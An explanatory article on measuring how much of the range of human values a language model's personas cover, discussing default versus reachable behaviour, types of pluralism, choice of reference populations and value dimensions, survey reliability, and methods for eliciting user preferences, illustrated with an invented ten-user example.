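# Measuring how much of the range of human values a language model's personas cover

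## What it means for a model's personas to cover human values

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which text comes next. The same model can write as a patient tutor, a parish priest or a blunt accountant, depending on its instructions and training. A persona is a stable pattern of behaviour like one of these. Since personas weigh values differently, a single model might suit people who disagree about religion, authority or duties to family. Testing this requires measuring how real people and the model's personas weigh values, then comparing the results.

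*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the message "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how people's preferences for a chatbot's reply diverge. One user wants a reply that affirms their faith and the strength it can give them. Another wants to hear that healing takes time, and may find any mention of faith intrusive. Both preferences are ordinary, but no single reply serves both users well.

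### From a text predictor to a persona

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. The first, pre-training, produces a base model, which has learned to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and arguments on web forums continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting these documents well means modelling the people in them, so a base model can continue a speech in the speaker's style or an argument in either person's style. It has no settled character of its own. It will probably sound like a preacher if its input opens like a funeral sermon, and like a nurse if its input opens like a hospital leaflet on grief.

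That input is the prompt. Prompting changes the text that the model continues but not its parameters, the billions of numbers set by training. Prompting alone is enough to make a rudimentary assistant. In one early method that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's question and let the base model write the Assistant's next line.

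Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on chosen examples. This changes the model's parameters, so the effect carries over into every later conversation. Post-training means any training after pre-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine which responses become more likely.

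Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one character from the many that the base model can simulate, though they are unsure how fully this explains chatbots. We can measure coverage without settling that question if we define a persona by what the model does under a given prompt, fine-tune or other setting. A persona family is then all the personas that a stated set of methods can produce from one base model. The definition includes the methods because a one-paragraph instruction and a fine-tune on a thousand letters of condolence may produce quite different families from the same base model.

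### Default, producible, reachable, wanted

People who argue over whether a model "can" speak to religious users are often talking about different sets of behaviour.

A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt specifies no perspective. To compare this with people's preferences, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. They placed the people's preferences and the models' answers on two axes from cross-national research on values. The first runs from traditional and religious belief to secular-rational values, and the second from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, meaning individual autonomy. In every country, people's preferences spread widely over both axes. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive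 side, and matched 41% of human preferences.

Even that figure overstates the models' coverage. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each axis and counted every person at or above both minimums, so a person could count as matched even if no model scored close to them. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

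Research on models' internal activity suggests the same. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles and looked for the main directions along which their internal activity differed between roles. The largest ran from bards and ghosts at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, with the default persona almost at the consultants' end. When the researchers shifted two base models' activity toward that end, the models mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often in completing the phrase "My job is to". How a character describes its job is only indirect evidence of how it would comfort the bereaved.

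Bereavement is also a relatively easy case. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested models on everyday ethical questions, and they averaged 0.084 on a yes-or-no scale of religious relevance, with higher ratings on grief and loss. A chatbot that responds well to a mourner may still leave religion out of its advice about a quarrel between neighbours.

The producible set is everything the model can output with some probability, and it is far larger than the default. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token v a score z(v) and turns the scores into probabilities:

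P(v | text so far) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that every token has a positive probability because an exponential is always positive. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is positive too. The model can therefore produce every finite text, but so can an untrained network with the same vocabulary, so we can't tell how well a model serves anyone from which texts it can produce.

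The replies a deployed system can produce depend partly on a sampling setting that has nothing to do with values. If the system could choose any token, however improbable, a reply of several hundred tokens would almost certainly include at least one bad choice, so operators exclude the least likely tokens. In the common method that Aboulalaâ describes, the system keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95, and discards the rest. Any reply that needs a discarded token then has probability zero.

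The useful quantity is the total probability of all replies of a kind, rather than the probability of one exact reply. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a chance of about one in 10³⁰, however ordinary it reads. If faith-affirming replies, counting every wording, come up once in a thousand tries, the model can produce them, but the religious mourner will almost never see one.

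The reachable set contains the behaviours that a specified set of prompts or training methods reliably produces. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses exact definitions from control theory to distinguish between what a user can reach from one starting prompt and what a user can reach from all of them. A simple trial by Zhang and colleagues shows that the reachable set can include behaviours that a model does not show by default. When they sampled four answers to a prompt independently, at least one expressed traditional values for 15% of prompts, averaged across models. When they asked the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. For survival values it rose from 30% to 53%. They conclude that the models have learned about these values but do not express them by default. Even with the instruction, 40% of prompts got no answer expressing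 traditional values, but the instruction did not name those values, and one that did might raise the share.

What people want is a fact about them, and it may not lie inside any of the other three. Models can also be made to behave in ways that few people want. For example, when Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the default persona, the models often fell into a mystical, theatrical style. That style is far from secular, but it is unlikely to console a churchgoer who has just lost a parent.

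Confusing these sets can make a model's coverage seem narrower or wider than it is. A critic who sees secular defaults may conclude that the model cannot speak to religious believers, when adding one sentence to the prompt might have been enough. A developer may make the opposite mistake after finding one good prayer in a log of outputs, even though no instruction reliably produces such a prayer.

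### Which views occur, and how often

A model's personas can include every view that occurs in a population (the support) and still misrepresent how common each view is (the density).

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented case. People in a group choose among three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%, while a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure equal to half the sum of the absolute differences, is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that 10% of the group prefers. A model could instead give all three answers but in badly skewed proportions, which would need a different remedy.

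Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that a set of personas should first span the whole range of people, which they call support. Such a set can be resampled to match any density by drawing some personas more often than others, but resampling cannot add a view that the set lacks. The argument is sound but incomplete, because resampling needs target proportions, and those have to come from data on real people.

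How much density matters depends on the use. A mourner who can choose a persona only needs the right one to exist, however few other people would choose it. A researcher who uses personas to forecast a survey also needs them to hold different values in the same proportions as the people surveyed.

Support depends on both whether personas stay within the human range and how much of that range they span. Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas per method with 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire. Personas built from only a name all fell within the human range, a perfect score for realism, because they clustered near its middle, and they spanned 28.1% of it. With the researchers' own method, 2% of personas fell outside the range, but the set spanned 62.9% of it. A model can easily stay within the human range by giving every persona much the same character, so a high realism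 score means little without a measure of spread.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A model with a wide range of personas can use that range in several ways. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard vocabulary by defining three kinds of pluralism.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its answer to a question contains all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" of politically acceptable ideas. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, the model would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions, and for leaving access as it is. It is hard to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that includes too many will give some claims more weight than they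 deserve.

A model is steerably pluralistic if it can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when told to. The religious mourner needs a model that can do this. Someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may caricature them. Told to answer as a Catholic, for example, it might produce a stock figure whom few Catholics would recognise. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist that a changed answer proves little. The instruction has to move the model's answers towards what the people in question actually say, and answers can move away from the default without getting any closer to that.

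A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the city's residents want broad expansion, the model argues for it half the time. Whether a model meets this standard depends on which population is chosen, and a model can match a population overall while misrepresenting groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one that picks option A 80% of the time and one that picks it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the combined population exactly.

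Sorensen and colleagues do not claim that every system should have all three properties, and they warn that the first and third can conflict. In the bereavement case, few mourners want a survey of reasonable attitudes to death, and fewer still want the tone of their condolences chosen at random in proportion to national opinion. Steerability matters most for a message like theirs. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found that current post-training can reduce steerability, as well as the range of valid outputs and the match to human distributions.

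Each measurement of a persona family bears mainly on one of the three.

| Measurement | What it asks | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of prompts and fine-tuning | Which perspectives can a user or developer bring about reliably? | Steerable |
| Coverage | What share of people have a persona near them? | Overton, across the family as a whole |
| In-boundary rate | What share of personas are near some real person? | Overton, as a check that the views are ones people hold |
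| Comparison of frequencies | Does each view occur as often as it does among people? | Distributional |
| Combination of values | Does a persona trade one value against another as people do? | Steerable |
| Shortfall | How much does a user lose by having to settle for the best available persona? | Steerable |
| Justified representation | Does every large enough group with a shared preference get something it approves of? | Between Overton and distributional, since both presence and group size count |

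Coverage only loosely fits Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues define by what a model shows in response to a question. A family of personas may include every view but show each user just one.

### Ten users and five personas

To illustrate these measurements, the invented example below uses the two axes from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A higher first number means more secular-rational and less traditional values, and a higher second number means more weight on self-expression and less on security.

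| Who | Positions (secular-rational, self-expression) |
|---|---|
| Users U1 to U4 | (8,8), (8,7), (7,8), (7,7) |
| Users U5 and U6 | (5,5), (5,6) |
| Users U7 to U9 | (2,2), (2,3), (3,2) |
| User U10 | (1,9) |
| Personas P1 to P4 | (8,8), (7,7), (6,7), (5,5) |
| Persona P5, perhaps reachable | (2,2) |

U1 would probably want the secular reply to the message about a loss, and U7 the religious one. For the nine users other than U10, the two numbers differ by at most one, so the more secular users also care more about self-expression. U10 is the most traditional user but also puts the most weight on personal autonomy. U10 might be a devout person who would welcome a reply that speaks of faith but resent one that told them how to mourn.

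The first four personas respond to ordinary instructions. The model can produce text in P5's manner, as it can produce any text, but only a test can show whether some prompt or fine-tuning makes it keep to that manner reliably.

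## Choosing the people and the value dimensions to test against

The ten invented users were each given two numbers. In a real test, we first have to choose the people and the value dimensions, and either choice can raise or lower the coverage figure even if the model stays the same.

### Whose values

A developer could compare its personas with the people of one country, with the people who use its product, or with the whole world.

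A country is the easiest population to measure. Censuses describe who lives there, and surveys such as the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, have already recorded many of their beliefs. A country would be a natural reference for a chatbot on a national health service's website. The difficulty is that people within a country disagree. A developer can split the sample by age, sex and religion to find groups that the personas miss, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that with finer groups, each estimate may be based on few respondents.

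A product's users are the people who gain or lose from its range of personas. No census describes them, so the developer has to survey them. The survey may miss people who left because the product served them badly. Suppose a persona covers a user if it lies within one point of them on both axes. Personas P1 to P4 then cover U1 to U6, or 60% of the ten users. If U7 to U9 had left because the chatbot never mentioned faith, a test on the remaining seven users would show 86% coverage from the same four personas.

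The whole world is the obvious reference for a general-purpose model, and the hardest to sample. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, offer a way to score how close a sample comes:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of group i in the sample and qᵢ is its share in the population. The index is one minus the total variation distance, so a perfect match scores 1.

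The score depends heavily on how finely one defines the groups. In a population with equal numbers of younger men, younger women, older men and older women, a sample of half younger men and half older women has the right balance of sexes and ages, so it scores 1 on sex and 1 on age. But it scores only 0.5 on the four combinations of sex and age, because it contains no younger women or older men.

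Hadfield and Konya found a similar drop in Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI that reaches roughly 1,000 people per wave in 50 to 70 countries. Averaged over seven waves, the survey scored 0.99 on gender, 0.83 on continent and 0.60 on country, but only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because there are 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age, and even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79. The imbalance between countries probably explains much of the rest.

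Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by counting under-represented people more heavily. Weighting makes the estimates less precise, and it can't restore a group with no respondents. Empty groups are the bigger problem for a coverage test, because personas lose no points for missing people who aren't in the reference. A sample can also score well on the index and still misrepresent people's values, because the index compares demographics. For example, older women who answer online surveys may hold different values from those who don't.

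Good data on a population still doesn't show that the population is the right one to use. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six frontier models to invent "a CEO in the United States" 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the target, which could be women's share of current US chief executives (33.0%), their share of US residents (49.8%) or an equal split between two categories (50%). Evaluators might also decide that fiction needs no target.

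Zheng and colleagues ask evaluators to defend four decisions: what they are assessing and for what use, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and how to turn all this into categories and numbers. For invented characters, they choose the residents of the place where the story is set and weight them equally. They reject the current workforce as a standard because it partly reflects past barriers to entry, unless the purpose is to simulate that workforce. The same reasoning is a reason not to use a product's current users to decide whom it should serve. Their choice of residents assumes that people have a claim to appear in stories set where they live, and they accept that other uses could call for a different population.

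Hadfield and Konya are also open about their default, which counts every person in the world equally. They note that a survey on AI governance might reasonably give more weight to countries with more influence over the technology. Equal weight seems the better starting point for a persona family meant to serve individuals.

### Four kinds of value space

Next, the developer needs dimensions on which to place both people and personas. These dimensions can come from a theory of values, raw survey questions, people's choices between replies, or embeddings of free text.

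Research on language models often borrows one of four theories. The sample questions below are paraphrases.

| Framework | What it describes | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Ten broad goals that guide people's choices: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism | How much are you like someone who finds it important to think up new ideas and be creative? |
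| Inglehart and Welzel's axes | Two axes that separate societies: traditional to secular-rational, and survival to self-expression | Which national aim matters most: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech? |
| Hofstede's dimensions | Six ways in which national cultures differ: power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence | In an ideal job, how important would enough time for your personal life be? |
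| Moral foundations | The concerns behind moral judgements: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | When you judge right and wrong, how relevant is it whether someone suffered emotionally? |

*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. People read short portraits of imaginary individuals and use a six-point scale to rate how much each one resembles them. *AI and My Values* (2026) uses a revised version with 57 items for 19 narrower values, and subtracts each person's average rating from all their scores. This shows which values someone puts first even if they agree with nearly every portrait.

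The question on national aims comes from the World Values Survey, and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives its full wording. Choosing to maintain order and fight rising prices counts towards survival values, while choosing to give people more say in government and protect free speech counts towards self-expression values.

These frameworks reduce a person to a handful of numbers with plain names, and decades of surveys supply human scores for comparison. But they measure only the differences between people that the theory already includes. None of the four, for example, has an axis for whether a mourner wants advice or just company. Hofstede designed his dimensions to compare countries, so they are also a poor guide to individuals.

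A match on a few dimensions is also weak evidence of a match on the others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) grouped 65 countries by their scores on some of Hofstede's six dimensions, then by their scores on all six. When the first grouping used only a few dimensions, it agreed with the second hardly better than chance. This was true of both human survey data and models' answers on behalf of each country. The test concerned countries, but it is a reason to doubt that a persona that matches U7 on religion will match them on everything else.

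Raw survey questions avoid some of this loss. Each question is its own dimension, so a gap in coverage points to a specific topic. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used 206 questions from the World Values Survey, including one on how important family is to the respondent. But if a survey has thirty questions about trust in institutions and three about religion, a simple average over questions gives trust ten times the weight. The survey's writers have then chosen the value space, as a theorist would, but less visibly.

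Dimensions can also come from what people choose. Researchers show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and fit a model that explains the choices. In a common version, person i gets a list of numbers uᵢ and reply a gets a list vₐ of the same length:

P(i prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−uᵢ · (vₐ − v_b)))

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The fitting procedure adjusts all the lists until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. Dimensions found this way can pick up preferences about tone or length that no theory of values mentions, but they have no names, so someone has to guess what each one means. They also depend on the replies that people saw. If every reply to the mourner was secular, people's choices could not show who wanted prayer.

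An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained program assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can embed a persona's replies and people's own writing, then measure the distances between them without a questionnaire. But texts with similar wording can express opposite values. "Your faith will carry you through this" and "You don't need faith to get through this" would probably get similar embeddings. Song, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). An embedding program matched 77–81% of questionnaire items to the value or personality trait they measure, but only 11–26% of realistic replies. The result was similar with five different programs, so distances between embeddings need to be checked against human judgements before they are used as a measure of distances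 between values.

### How the space changes the figure

The invented example shows how much coverage depends on the choice of dimensions. If P5 proves reachable, and a persona must still lie within one point of a user on every axis to cover that user, the five personas cover nine of the ten users, all but U10 at (1,9).

If we drop the self-expression axis, coverage rises to 100%, because U10 is at 1 on the remaining axis and P5 is at 2. U10 still puts far more weight on autonomy than P5 does, but the test no longer measures that difference.

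Adding a dimension can do the reverse. Suppose a third axis measures how much weight someone gives to family duty over their own plans. U2, U4, U6, U8 and U10 score 8 on it, the others score 2, and all five personas score 8. Coverage falls to 40%. The personas spread well over the first two axes but share a single view of family, which a two-axis test would not reveal.

Under this rule, an extra axis can only remove matches, so coverage figures from a two-axis space and a 206-question space are not comparable. It is better to choose the dimensions before looking at the personas and to report coverage in at least two spaces. For example, a developer might use Schwartz's ten values as one space and a set of topics on which its users are known to disagree as the other. If coverage is high in one and low in the other, the developer can look for gaps in the space with low coverage.

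### Do survey answers predict what a model does?

Theory-based dimensions and raw survey questions both rely on questionnaire answers. People's answers have predicted their behaviour fairly well, but a persona's answers might only show that the model can predict how such a person would answer.

For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built test items that look more like ordinary requests. They took 104 queries from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and an American advice column. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each, giving 520 pairs of query and reply. They had first asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed particular values, but only 11% matched the intended value.

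Han and colleagues used people's reactions to decide which value each reply measured. They recruited 681 people, and about 46 of them rated each reply on how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. A reply became an item for tradition, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' tradition scores. This is stricter than asking annotators which value a text seems to express. When Han and colleagues applied the same check to samples from two earlier datasets, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their labels.

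The method tests 5,200 correlations, one for each pairing of 520 replies with ten values, and chance alone could push more than 200 of them past the threshold. Han and colleagues found 549, including negative ones, so a fair number may be flukes. The labels do carry some information, though. Song and colleagues later worked out the links from some of the raters and tested them on the rest, who identified more with replies that matched their own questionnaire scores.

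Han and colleagues then had 44 models rate the replies. The models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction, and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement. But a model that rates a reply as "like me" is still describing itself, and it hasn't written anything.

Song and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, calculated the probability that each of eight open models would write each reply, and ranked the ten values by the average probability of the replies linked to them. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire gave similar rankings for the same model, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the reply probabilities was only about 0.3. One likely reason is that the models could usually tell which value a questionnaire item was about, but did little better than chance with the realistic replies.

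The researchers also tested personas by prompting the model with a sex, an age group, a political side or a level of education. On the 40-item questionnaire, the personas' values shifted in roughly the same directions as the real groups' values, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was −0.03 when measured from reply probabilities. A persona family could therefore appear to cover old and young, or left and right, on a questionnaire while its replies to ordinary requests did not reflect the differences between those groups.

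This is strong evidence against relying on questionnaires alone, although GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and a model may find a reply improbable because of its style rather than its values. The personas were also only demographic labels, and a prompt that described someone's values in detail might carry over better.

Other tests had similar results. Shen and colleagues had models rate possible actions in everyday situations, such as taking elderly parents-in-law into the home. In most cases the ratings correlated only 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' survey answers. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questions about traits on which chatbots differ, such as caution and wordiness. The models' self-descriptions still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

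The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what the models did, and the frontier models were no better than the small ones. Neither Contreras nor Blandfort and Pawar tested values, so their results support the general doubt about self-description rather than any claim about a particular value.

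### Wording and the order of options

A more basic problem with survey answers is that they change when nothing of substance has changed. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions, varying only the order of the options and whether the model answered with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

More recent work finds the same problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that flipping the answer scale moved average responses by about 0.20 on a 0–1 scale, both for prompted personas and for models fine-tuned to represent particular groups. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues compared five versions of the same questions on three small instruction-tuned models. The version with reversed options disagreed with the others on 47–51% of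 questions, compared with 28–45% for the other four. When they trained models on one group's opinions and then reversed the options, the models often appeared to favour the other group, because they had partly learned which option number to pick rather than which opinion to express.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports a survey of media habits in which up to 14% of personas changed an answer when they took the same questionnaire twice, and up to 32% did when the questions were in random order.

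Even the way a model produces its answer can change the result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured the average squared gap between models' answers and those of real populations. For one Mistral model that reasoned before answering, the gap to Americans was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 when the model always took the most likely next token. The first gap is fairly small, but the second is more than twice the largest gap between two human populations in the study, which was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

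People aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), human participants saw a few scenarios twice in one session, with the options reordered, and gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison with the models, but a persona that changes some of its answers isn't necessarily less stable than a person. Shen and colleagues also found that larger models were more stable.

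Testers can easily reduce the effects of option order and wording by asking each question in both orders and several wordings, averaging the answers, and reporting their spread. If two personas differ by less than that spread, the test hasn't shown that they differ. Averaging doesn't address the gap between answers and behaviour, so it makes sense to place people on the value dimensions using questionnaires, and to place personas on the same dimensions by scoring their replies to realistic requests.

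### Which values ought to be covered

A coverage score counts every person in the reference as someone the personas should reach. An eleventh user, U11, might despise an ethnic minority and want a chatbot that shares the feeling. If no persona does, the score records a gap, though most people would consider that absence a success.

The case for leaving such values out starts with Zheng and colleagues' point about demographic targets, that a fact about a population isn't yet a reason for a model to match it. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, add that even an accurate portrayal can help keep a harmful hierarchy in place. They would judge AI outputs by whether people can take part in society as equals, a standard from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. They apply it to how models depict social groups and not to persona families, but it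 extends naturally to U11. A persona that reliably expressed contempt for a minority would fail this standard however faithfully it copied U11's views. Leaving that persona out needn't cause ignorance, because a model can explain to a historian why people held cruel beliefs without adopting them.

The case against exclusions is that someone has to decide what to exclude, and minorities have reason to fear that decision. Engelmann and Susser themselves count omission as a harm, along with erasure, in which a model gives a group the traits of a more dominant one. They also stress that members of a group often disagree about what represents them, so it is unclear who has the authority to decide. Models already lean secular by default, so a developer used to that might see ordinary religious conviction as extreme.

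Much of the disagreement depends on the reason for excluding a persona. A rule against personas that deny other people equal standing would exclude U11 but wouldn't exclude U7 for their faith. A rule against views that most people find strange or offensive could also exclude U7 and U10. The first rule is much easier to defend, but it doesn't settle every case. Many sincere believers, including women, hold that a wife should defer to her husband. Critics will say that this denies women equal standing, and many of those women will answer that it is the critics who refuse to take them seriously. The two sides can use Fraser's standard to identify what they need to argue about, but they can't use it to calculate a number.

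A developer can at least keep this judgement out of the coverage score by separately reporting the regions it excluded on purpose. For example, Han and colleagues found that models gave little weight to either power or tradition, and a developer might have intended the low weight on power without ever noticing the low weight on tradition.

Excluding U11 but not U4 requires a dimension that separates them, because they could have the same position on the two original axes. Suppose the developer adds an axis for regard for outsiders, on which U11 is far from every persona and the other ten users are close to all of them. If P5 is reachable, the family covers nine of eleven people, or 82%. Without U11, it covers nine of ten, or 90%. If the developer also excluded U10 as too unusual, they could report 100%. The published result should therefore give the figure with and without exclusions, and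 state each exclusion rule, who set it, and what share of the human reference it removed.

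## Asking real users what they prefer

Once the developer has chosen the people and the dimensions, they have to find out where each person stands on those dimensions. A values questionnaire is a start, but a person's general values may not determine which replies they want from a chatbot. The two axes in the survey by Zhang and colleagues separate countries well in general surveys of values, but the survey's five countries looked much alike on both axes when people chose between replies to everyday messages.

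### What each method reveals and hides

Researchers can ask people to rate replies, compare two replies, pick one from a larger set, or describe what they want in their own words. They can also watch what people do.

Ratings show how strongly people feel. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each person wrote an opening message, often about their values or something controversial, and rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A slider can show that someone disliked every reply, which a forced choice can't. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

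Before they talked to any model, the participants had also rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy. Those ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the task design might explain this. Whatever the cause, it is risky to infer someone's choices from what they say matters to them in general.

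Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of different scales, because each person only has to say which of two replies is better. The answer doesn't show whether the preferred reply was good or why the person preferred it. Kirk and colleagues found that longer replies tended to score higher and refusals lower, so a comparison meant to test the effect of religion may instead test the effect of length. Researchers can limit this by matching replies for length and style.

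Picking one reply from four is quicker, since a single choice shows that the user preferred that reply to three others. But it doesn't show how the user would rank those three, and similar replies split the vote. If two replies are secular and one is religious, the religious reply can get the most votes even though most people wanted a secular one.

Free text is the only direct way to learn about a wish that the researchers never thought of, but people often can't describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared people's written instructions for an AI agent with choices the same people made. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the written instructions did, and people often misjudged which method was more accurate. A likely reason, which *DimSteer* (2026) draws from psychology research, is that people often form a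 preference only when they see the options. For example, a mourner may not know that they want a less deferential reply until they read one.

Free text is also harder to score. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) handles this by splitting people's answers into separate claims and checking how many of those claims appear in a model's output.

Observed behaviour includes what people type, whether they rephrase a question and whether they come back. It shows what people talk to a chatbot about. In PRISM, for example, older participants raised elections and travel more often than younger ones. But behaviour can't show how someone would have reacted to a reply they never received, and spending a long time with a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean approving of it. A mourner who talks to one until four in the morning may be finding comfort or may be unable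 to stop.

### Turning comparisons into a position

The earlier formula for pairwise choices is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks one reply over another depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores for that person. If one reply scores d higher, the person picks it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when d is 1, and 95% when d is 3.

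To get a position from this, suppose that a reply's score falls with the square of its distance from the person. Take a faith-affirming reply at 2 on the traditional-to-secular axis and a secular reply at 8, and divide the squared distances by 12 to keep the numbers simple. For a person at x, the faith-affirming reply leads by

((x − 8)² − (x − 2)²) / 12 = 5 − x

U7, at 2, therefore picks the faith-affirming reply 95% of the time. U5, at 5, picks it 50% of the time, and U1, at 8, picks it 5% of the time.

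In a real study, researchers know the choices and have to estimate x from them. If a new user picks the faith-affirming reply in three of four such comparisons, the best estimate is the x at which the formula gives 75%. That requires 5 − x = ln 3, or about 1.1, so x is about 3.9. Four comparisons are weak evidence, because a user with x = 5 would produce the same result a quarter of the time.

If the user picks the faith-affirming reply all four times, the estimate goes past the end of the scale, because a more extreme position always fits those choices a little better. Researchers prevent this by assuming at the start that a new user probably falls within the range of other people's positions. They also have to estimate the divisor, here 12, from the data, because it sets how consistently the model assumes people choose.

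### Asking fewer questions

An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) describes how this works. The system uses data from people who have answered every question to learn which preferences go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. When a new user answers a question, the system updates its estimate of all their preferences, including those it hasn't asked about. It then asks the remaining question expected to reduce the uncertainty in that estimate most.

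Bose and colleagues used simulated users, but *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on real answers to the World Values Survey from people in the United States and Britain. The researchers measured how much better they could predict some of a person's answers if they knew the rest. Their system achieved 94% of that improvement after about 8 of 131 questions. A standard adaptive test, which treats every answer as a sign of one underlying trait, achieved at most 42%.

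An adaptive system can ask fewer questions because it assumes that a new person resembles earlier ones, which is a problem for a coverage test. Among the ten invented users, those with traditional values mostly put little weight on self-expression. Once an answer places someone near 2 on the first axis, the system will predict a low score on the second and may never ask about autonomy. That prediction would be right for U7 but badly wrong for U10, at (1,9), the sort of person that personas are likely to miss. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could ask more questions of people whose answers don't fit the usual pattern. A simpler safeguard is to ask everyone a few randomly chosen questions, then check how well the system predicted the answers.

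### People can choose only from what they see

A comparison reveals a value only if the replies differ on it. Suppose the model under test writes both replies to the mourner, and they are at 7 and 8 on the axis. By the same formula, U7 picks the less secular reply 71% of the time and U1 picks it 48%. When one reply was at 2, the figures were 95% and 5%. With replies this close together, researchers would need many more comparisons to tell the two users apart. If both replies were at the same point, no number of comparisons would be enough.

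Such data can also be misleading. A developer might place people by averaging the positions of the replies they chose. U7 would then land between 7 and 8 on this axis, close to personas P1 and P2, and could count as covered. The model would pass because people could express their preferences only by choosing among its own replies.

Sampling more replies doesn't solve this if the model keeps giving the same kind of reply. Developers who collect preferences usually sample the replies in a set independently, but only 15% of such sets of four included a traditional reply (see the first section). Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature and found that higher settings, which make a model pick less likely words more often, did not consistently widen the range of values. A model can therefore vary its wording a lot and still express the same values.

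To fix this, they instructed the model to write four replies at once with diverse values, which raised that share to 60%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each reply makes others of the same kind less likely in that set. At that rate, someone who judges twenty sets will see a traditional reply in about twelve of them, compared with three under ordinary sampling.

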